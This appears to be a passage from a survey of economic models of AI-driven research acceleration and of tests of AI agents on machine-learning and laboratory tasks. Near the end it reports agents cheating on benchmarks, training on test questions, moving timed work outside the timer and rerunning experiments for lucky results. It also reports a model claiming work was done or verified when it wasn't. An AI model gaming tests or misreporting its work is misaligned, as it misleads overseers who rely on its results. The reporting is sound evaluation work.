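| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

When labour grows only tenfold, the pace is similar for every ρ between −0.4 and 0. A company that had just expanded its research workforce tenfold would therefore learn little about how soon it would hit a ceiling. The ceilings are also very sensitive to α. If compute's share is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

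These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Once labour is so abundant that more of it hardly helps, research effort stops growing while this difficulty keeps rising, so progress slows. If ρ is below zero, any software intelligence explosion must therefore eventually fade, unless ideas get easier to find. Software could still improve a great deal before then if ρ is only slightly below zero.

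According to Davidson, estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Critics at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that if AI research were similar, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

### What AI companies' spending shows

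Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their method relies on changes in prices. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. In symbols:

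ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their pay, p is the price of compute and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. The estimated σ was 2.58, so when pay rose 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. With an elasticity above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that whether progress accelerates still depends on the original condition, r > 1.

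Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers can learn what works in the largest models only from experiments of nearly the same size. Under this assumption, progress depends on how many such experiments a company can run, which is determined by its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its leading models. Chips got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

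In that case, an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, so that even a fixed team of people could produce one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. The same companies' data therefore imply that an explosion is possible if small experiments remain informative as models grow, and close to impossible if they don't.

The assumption about large experiments still allows researchers to extrapolate from smaller models, as long as the ratio between the size of the experiments and the size of the leading model stays the same. For example, they might always need experiments at a thousandth of the leading model's scale. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate from a ten-thousandth and then a millionth, they could run a growing number of useful experiments on the same chips. The disagreement about compute is largely about whether they could learn to do this.

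Whitfill and Wu don't claim to have settled the question, and their data are too weak to settle it. They had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

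An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Using a fixed ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose role the researchers wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The simpler model also has a problem. If total compute were what mattered, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the estimate, but it reversed the conclusion.

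### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, closer to zero than most estimates from other industries. He points out that those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated AI research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure what happens when firms hire more workers, not when the workers become cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because firms have time to reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. He suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

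This is a good reason to distrust the figures from manufacturing, but a weaker reason to believe in a particular value of ρ. The point about reorganising is also less convincing than it looks, because a research team may need experiments to find out which new way of working is better, and limited compute would then slow the reorganisation too.

Davidson's most important argument applies to AI research in particular. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Chemists don't get this benefit, because finding a good compound doesn't make the next test on tumour cells cheaper. On this argument, the amount of thinking and the number of experiments both grow during an intelligence explosion, even if the number of chips doesn't.

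Sceptics can answer that greater efficiency also reduces the compute needed to train the leading model. If the company uses the compute it saves to build a more capable model, it still can't run more near-frontier experiments. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were so important, but it didn't. However, the leading companies may have kept running plenty of them by buying more chips, even as everyone else fell behind. In that case, the worldwide decline is weak evidence about the limit that one company would face with a fixed stock of chips.

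He also argues that the ceilings are too low. A limit below ten times today's pace seems implausible to him, because unlimited superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, make every part of the software faster and learn more from small models. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports this with a thought experiment. It compares a normal AI company with one that has the same total computing power but a fiftieth of the time to use it, a fifth of the staff and nobody better than today's median researcher. The slow company would presumably achieve far less. If slower and weaker researchers would make such a difference, faster and better ones might too.

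The two cases aren't quite symmetrical, though, because the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use well, while researchers at real AI companies say they want more compute. Extra labour could therefore be very valuable up to about today's level and much less valuable beyond it. It would be a coincidence if its value fell just as AI began to take over the research, but the demand for compute is some evidence that this will happen.

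Davidson is unsure, giving a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will at some point bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. He also thinks compute probably wouldn't matter much in the early stages. The table only partly supports this, because with a thousand times today's labour, the pace is about 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0.

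### The strength of the loop in 2026

Researchers may be able to measure the loop without knowing exactly how labour and compute combine. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one after one pass through the loop. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their figures, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

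For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, those 0.065 points must therefore raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% for each full point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. An average of 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

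Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up the staff's work raises total research output by less, because research also depends on compute. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain from each point has probably been rising, so the latest point may have brought a considerably larger gain than the first.

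The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it improves tenfold. If that estimate is right and research inputs have only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself. If research inputs have grown faster than threefold, as they may have since companies began using coding agents heavily, the threshold rises. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore provides weak evidence that this acceleration hasn't started, and little evidence about how soon it might.

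Besides limiting experiments, fixed computing power could weaken the loop because some better algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme illustration by Cunningham and colleagues, a model's capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used to train the model. With T fixed, raising A increases capability only until A reaches T, and raising it further has no effect until the company gets more chips. Algorithms may have favoured large models in the past only because developers expected to build large models and looked for methods that suited them. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find algorithms that suit the compute they have.

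AI companies could do a lot to reduce this uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random to show how much their progress depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### More AI researchers and better ones

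Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

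An explosion needs both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same chips across all of them. With the elasticity Tadepalli uses, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the maximum amount of research about sixfold, but the company can reach that maximum only if it has enough AI labour. An explosion can happen in this model even though AI never takes over every task.

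Tadepalli calculates separate versions of r for capability and efficiency. To estimate capability, he uses data from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every four to seven months. The resulting estimates of r are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both have to exceed 1, and they do in 49% of simulations that allow for the uncertainty.

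Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest progress in efficiency led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Whether Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold above or below 9% depends on the same uncertain number, so better data on it would help with both models. The figure of 49% is probably too high as an overall estimate, because Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

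### Parallel work and training time

Some delays would remain even with plenty of compute for experiments. In Jones's equation, each extra researcher may help less than the last, but enough of them can produce any speed of progress, even a doubling of efficiency in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. AI research has similar delays. Many calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need time to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating work.

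Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can let a project use more researchers at once. Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing AI workforce, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly than technology in general, automation might speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

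Nobody has good estimates of how quickly these tools improve. AI systems may coordinate more easily than people, since copies of a model can share code and results immediately and don't need years of training. But Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain without removing the limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing at what group size the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

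In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) focuses on the *generation time*, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to develop a better system before it can use that system to develop the next one. If the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a quarter of a month and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two months. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any period. Growth can then still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a particular date, whereas in the simple equation it does when r is above 1.

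Progress could still be fast with a minimum generation time. If each generation doubled efficiency and took three months, efficiency would rise 16-fold in a year, compared with about threefold a year recently. With one-month generations, it would rise about 4,000-fold. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI takes over the work, settle at a new and much faster exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and then level off as the remaining improvements run out.

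The most obvious obstacle to shorter rounds is that training a leading model takes months. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can get around this by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, or by making training more efficient so that a new model reaches a given level of ability sooner. It isn't clear how much either could help. Changes to the software around a model can take only seconds, but Ord expects the gains from them to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

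He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, because growth figures alone could mislead. For example, a measure of AI's abilities that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would not reach infinity at any finite date, though its accelerating growth might suggest that it would.

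## Economic models of how gains in AI software reach other fields

A more efficient AI algorithm lets researchers run the next AI experiment with less compute, but it doesn't make a tumour cell divide faster or shorten the hours a powder must spend in a furnace. Advances in AI software could therefore speed up further AI research for a while as laboratory work continues at its old pace.

This contrast holds up fairly well, with some exceptions. AI researchers lose part of their advantage if they need experiments close in size to the leading models, as Whitfill and Wu assumed in their second estimate. Laboratory methods also improve. Gene sequencing and better microscopes, which Amodei counts among the discoveries that drive biology, let scientists learn more from each experiment, and scientists sometimes use one new instrument to invent the next. But a new microscope has to be built and sold,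 and people have to learn to use it, whereas an AI company can start using a better algorithm almost at once. Chemists who simulate molecules on computers are somewhere in between. Cheaper chips help them as much as they help AI researchers, but a cheaper way to train language models helps them only if their simulations rely on similar models.

AI software can still help laboratories in the three ways that Amdahl's law leaves out. Prediction can replace some experiments, better planning can help researchers choose more informative ones, and robots and investment can let a laboratory run more experiments at once.

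Suppose a materials laboratory has 1,000 candidate compounds and a furnace that handles ten a day, so testing them all takes 100 days. If a model can reliably rule out 800, testing the rest takes 20 days. If it also ranks the remaining 200 well enough for the team to find a good one halfway down the list, the search takes ten days. With five furnaces, it takes two days. The search is then 50 times faster, although each furnace runs at the same speed as before. But if the chosen compound must then pass a 90-day durability test, the whole project falls only from 190 days to 92.

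Prediction and planning require an AI system with extensive knowledge of materials, while extra capacity requires machines and money. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect the returns from AI to differ between fields and between stages of research. They contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where observations that contradict existing theory are rare. They also think AI is better at design, with tools such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, than at coming up with questions.

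### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress in AI software could accelerate while little else does. They split AI's abilities into *narrow capabilities*, which help to improve AI algorithms, and *broad capabilities*, which are useful across the economy. More efficient algorithms can raise both. But only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so progress in algorithms can keep accelerating even if broad capabilities hardly improve.

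Let F be the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic progress rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of people and chips fixed. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if F is above 1. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

F + q > 1

where q is what Cunningham and colleagues call the *superelasticity*. An ordinary elasticity would say how much broad capabilities improve when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The superelasticity says how that response changes as the algorithms keep getting better. If q is zero, broad capabilities respond as strongly as before and accelerate along with the software. If q is negative, each further gain in efficiency helps less outside AI research.

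For example, suppose F is 1.3 and q is −0.5. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 23%, but the response of broad capabilities to further gains weakens by about 29%. The growth rate of broad capabilities therefore falls by about 13%, even as efficiency grows faster. If a 1% gain in efficiency at first raised broad capabilities by 1%, and the response kept weakening at this rate, broad capabilities could never rise more than about 7.4-fold, however much efficiency improved.

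Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could make q negative. An AI system can learn to improve algorithms from quick runs on a computer, but it needs results from animals to learn how drugs affect them, so it might become better than the best programmers at programming while remaining mediocre at toxicology.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two conflicting arguments about how scarce data would be. One is that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would ease the shortage. The other is that most of this progress has come from better data, which would make the shortage worse. Both arguments are about language models, which could start from an enormous supply of text, whereas a laboratory that studies a rare disease may have a few hundred samples.

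The closest thing to a measurement of q gives some support to the expectation of broad gains. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by almost the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, so Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity for AI capabilities in general is close to zero. But the index combines tests taken on a computer, so it could keep rising at the same rate even if AI's usefulness at the laboratory bench levelled off.

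The split between narrow and broad progress is also a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Fast progress could extend to any work that a computer can check easily, including mathematics, software and parts of computational chemistry that might lead to new materials. An AI system built to score well on AI research could also discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. Those algorithms would quickly extend the gains to other fields, especially those where data is scarcest.

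### Research fields that speed one another up

In one simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output becomes infinite in the model's equations. The simulation appears in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

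The model is an *innovation network*, in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. Suppose AI can do a fifth of the tasks in every sector, including research. AI workers then help produce goods and improve AI algorithms and chips. Better algorithms and chips let companies run more AI workers for the same money, which is the technological feedback. The extra goods make the economy richer, so it can buy more chips, which is the economic feedback. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

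A stripped-down example with two research fields shows how the loops combine. Suppose the number of AI workers that a company can run depends on the efficiency of its software multiplied by the amount of computing that its budget buys. AI does a share a of the research tasks in each field, and each field has its own returns to research effort, r. When the AI workforce grows by 1%, research effort in a field grows by a × 1%, and the field's technology eventually improves by r × a × 1%. Growth accelerates if the improvements in software (field 1) and hardware (field 2) together add more than 1% to the workforce:

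r₁·a₁ + r₂·a₂ > 1

If AI does all software research and r₁ is 0.9, the software loop would fade by itself. If AI also does 5% of hardware research and r₂ is 5, the total is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, and growth accelerates. These values are invented, but hardware does seem to have this kind of influence. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues say that the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in hardware than in other fields. In their model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods.

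Davidson and colleagues also calculate that if AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. These figures are low mainly because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so abundant AI labour can always make up for a shortage of something else. They acknowledge that the six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks, which they think are important, but find that explosive growth can still happen with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

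The simulation also assumes that AI does all software research, including choosing experiments, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over later than coding.

The model includes no minimum time for a laboratory experiment. According to Davidson and colleagues, whether growth is explosive depends only on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Laboratory delays do affect the historical estimates, because past researchers could work only as fast as their experiments allowed. But those estimates come from periods when research effort grew slowly, and nothing in the equations prevents a field from finishing a three-month study in a day once its research effort has grown enough.

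The effect of a delay depends on whether it lies inside the feedback loop. A better cancer drug doesn't add AI workers, so a long drug trial would hold back that drug without slowing the growth of AI. A delay in hardware, such as the wait for a new chip factory, would slow everything, because the simulation relies on steady hardware improvement to strengthen the software loop. The six-year figure is therefore most vulnerable to physical delays in chip-making.

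### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies many of these models, expects a slower acceleration. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. They still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. He calls tasks like these *weak links*, because they limit what the rest of the work can achieve. He expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

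Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify this idea using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If AI made the tasks software now does infinitely productive, output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. Even infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

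The same arithmetic applies to a field of research. The table shows how much total research effort would rise if AI labour grew a millionfold and everything else stayed the same.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | Elasticity of 1, as in Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 times | 1.05 times | 1.02 times |
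| 50% | 1,000 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 95% | 500,000 times | 20 times | 3.6 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and other research inputs were 1, even a laboratory science in which AI did 5% of the work would speed up without limit as AI labour kept growing. But research effort could not exceed 3.6 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.3, even in a field where AI did 95% of the work.

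Economic history gives some support to the lower elasticities. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while the share of income that went to capital rose only from 35% to 42%. With an elasticity of 1, capital's share should have risen roughly in step with the share of tasks. They also calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. Better machines for the old tasks would have achieved little, because the other tasks would have limited output. For a laboratory, this suggests that giving AI more kinds of work matters more than making it better at reading papers.

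The task figures are uncertain, though. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their central finding is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

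Jones and Tonetti then project future growth with a model in which machines can take over research as well as ordinary production. If automation continues at the pace of private business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

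Readers of this work disagree about which projection to believe. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, argues that Jones has strong reasons to expect modest effects. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does, so *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

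The two models differ on how much automation it takes for growth to explode. Without bottlenecks, Davidson and colleagues find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough, while in Jones and Tonetti's model machines must first take over nearly all the work. Once Davidson and colleagues allow for bottlenecks, their result also depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti's does. Neither set of headline results can show whether AI research would speed up first and then speed up laboratory science. Davidson and colleagues model research fields separately, but their six-year simulation has no weak links. Jones and Tonetti's model includes weak links but assumes that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so AI research isn't a separate activity and can't speed up before biology.

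### Machines and money inside a laboratory

The economist Benjamin Jones applies the idea of bottlenecks to individual research fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks that people or machines can do, counting microscopes and centrifuges as machines along with AI. To design a cancer drug, for instance, researchers have to identify a harmful mutation, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. An AI system might become superb at predicting protein structures and still leave most of this work to people and other machines.

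He shows that a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 30% of its budget on machines of all kinds, making them all 10% better speeds up its progress by about 3%. If it spends 2% of its budget on AI, making the AI 10% better speeds up its progress by about 0.2%. The gain from each further improvement shrinks as the machines get better at the same tasks, and grows as they take over new ones. The rule is useful for small changes, but it doesn't account for a discovery that would make half of the experiments unnecessary, because his list of tasks is fixed.

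The table assumes that the money and people freed by AI do nothing else. Benjamin Jones's model is much more favourable to laboratories on this point, because a laboratory that saves on analysis can spend more on technicians, furnaces and animals. If AI did 95% of the tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity were 0.3, moving the whole budget to the other 5% would make research about 72 times as fast as if people did everything, compared with 3.6 times if the freed resources went unused. If tasks couldn't replace one another at all, research would be 20 times as fast, which is the limit in Amdahl's law.

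These large gains depend on what the last 5% consists of. Extra money can buy another furnace or train another technician, but it can't shorten the wait for a biological process. A chemist with hundreds of independent samples would therefore gain much more from a bigger budget than a biologist who must wait for each generation of mice to mature before breeding the next.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how AI changes the balance between scientists and capital. They compared two mature uses of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, with US research and development in general. Progress depended notably more on capital when researchers used deep learning. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore expect laboratories that adopt it to give each scientist more computing power, and they calculate that a widespread shift of this kind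 would permanently raise the economic growth rate.

This result is encouraging for laboratory science but incomplete. If biologists come to depend on computing as heavily as AI researchers do, falling computing costs will help them too. But Besiroglu and colleagues measured the value of computing power, and biologists also need incubators, reagents and animals, whose prices don't fall as computing prices do. A field could become more dependent on capital and still be limited by a shortage of equipment or animal facilities rather than computing.

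### What economists have and haven't measured

Outside AI, economists have good evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady progress required ever more research effort, and Davidson and colleagues use estimates from the same study. Economists also know labour's share of income well from national accounts. Jones and Tonetti cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in ordinary production.

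None of this measures how easily thinking can replace experiments in a particular laboratory science. Figures from ordinary industry may understate it, because better management can't reduce the four wheels each car needs, whereas a better idea may halve the number of experiments a biologist needs. They may also overstate it, because a factory rarely has to wait three months to find out whether a part works.

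Nobody has measured the superelasticity for broad capabilities either, or the effect of better AI on total economic output. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on output beyond surveys of businesses in general. In one survey, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

Benjamin Jones's model suggests instead measuring, for each field, the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well and how cheaply it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The last is the hardest to observe. One option is to adapt the survey that Cunningham and colleagues propose for AI companies, and ask heads of laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice as much analysis, twice as much bench capacity, or both. If doubling analysis alone would add almost nothing but doubling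 both would nearly double progress, the elasticity of substitution between analysis and bench work in that field is probably low.

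## Controlled tests on machine-learning tasks and on laboratory tasks

Controlled tests give the most direct evidence of how much research AI can do in each field. Researchers either give AI systems a fixed task and compare their results with people's, or randomly choose which people get AI help and measure the effect. These tests are easier to run on machine learning than on laboratory work.

*RE-Bench*, by Wijk and colleagues at METR (2024), was one of the first tests to compare AI agents with people on AI research. It has seven tasks, such as making a program run faster on a GPU, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents found quick improvements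 but then gained less from extra time than people did. The agents used 2024 models, which are now far out of date.

### Training a model in ten hours

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) set a longer and more open task in *PostTrainBench*. They gave each agent a small language model that had learned to predict text but couldn't yet follow instructions well, and told it to raise the model's score on one test, such as a mathematics or coding test. Developers call this work post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours, one GPU and internet access, but no starter code or data.

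In March 2026, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers had trained scored 51.1%. Most agents did no better than the much simpler method of showing the untrained model a few worked examples before each question, which scored 18.1%.

In one run, an agent had to improve a model that had solved none of the coding problems in an initial check. It collected about 203,000 training examples but underestimated how long training would take. This first attempt ran out of time after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done, which used more than half of the time available for the whole run. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, tracked down a missing file and fitted in one more round. The final model solved 37% of the problems. The agent's thinking cost $4.62, while the GPU cost up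 to $30.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports a score of 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than GPT-6. Most of the remaining gap is in a few subjects. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the official ones at turning requests into correctly formatted commands for other programs (94% against 85%) and came close at coding (64% against 71%), but did far worse at creative writing (26% against 70%).

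The official models are an awkward comparison, though. Their developers used thousands of GPU hours and wanted one model that could do many things, whereas each agent had ten hours on one GPU and a single test to prepare for. A score below 51.1% therefore doesn't mean that an agent is worse than an engineer working under the same limits.

*TrainExplorer* also identifies two weaknesses in these agents. They tend to stay with the first training method they choose, and they often change several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped. Its own system draws up a list of possible methods from more than 300 papers and then changes one component at a time. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, this raised the score from 31.7% to 39.0%.

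### What AI companies found in their own tests

AI companies publish a *system card* with each major model, a report on what the model can do and how risky it might be. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model's scores on machine-learning tasks with the scores Anthropic considers equal to a given number of hours of skilled human work. Mythos Preview made a piece of chip software run 399 times faster, above the 300 times Anthropic counts as 40 hours' work. The model also passed the 40-hour mark at forecasting a series of data. It fell short of that mark at building a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, because it passed 77% of the hardest checks and needed to pass 90%.

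These scores depend on the set-up as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same chip software run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard set-up and 427 times faster with an experimental one. The chip scores also come from each model's best attempt. That makes sense if a company can keep the best result and discard the rest, but it is a poor measure of reliability.

By September 2026, recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of these tests, and Anthropic did not run them on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The company still judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. The reasons are clearer in its June card for Claude Mythos 5, which draws on 886 everyday uses of that model. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. For example, it called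 a new software release healthy after looking for only one type of error, and it later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Anthropic thinks AI systems generally do worse in real work than on well-specified tests, in biology as well as in software.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test closer to daily research, built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, or 32 of the 41. The nine failures matter because an unnoticed bug can waste a long training run. On a separate task, speeding up the training of a small language model, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show it could design and run the training of a leading model.

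Models sometimes raise their scores by cheating. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions and submitting models that others had already trained. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview moved the slow part of a calculation outside the timed section. On an ordinary optimisation job, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. The testers excluded or penalised the cheating they found, so the published scores should be roughly right. But in real research somebody would have to catch the cheating, which adds to the work of checking results.

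### Skilled programmers with and without AI

A model can do well on every test above and still not save a skilled person any time. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) measured how AI affected the time programmers took to finish their work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

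METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because programmers had begun to leave out the tasks on which AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

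The two rounds suggest that AI went from slowing these programmers down to speeding them up within about a year, though the size of the gain is unclear. The trials covered ordinary programming, not AI research. They are most useful as a warning about surveys, including the self-reported gains that AI companies publish, because the programmers in the original trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

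### Choosing the next laboratory experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the start-up Gamow Labs, tests how well AI agents choose the next step in a project, a decision laboratory scientists make all the time. It uses 20 such decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. It gives the agents everything the laboratory knew at the time and marks each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no points based on what the laboratory concluded and did. Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* is a separate test with 1,892 tasks that puts more weight on finding the right papers, figures and database entries.

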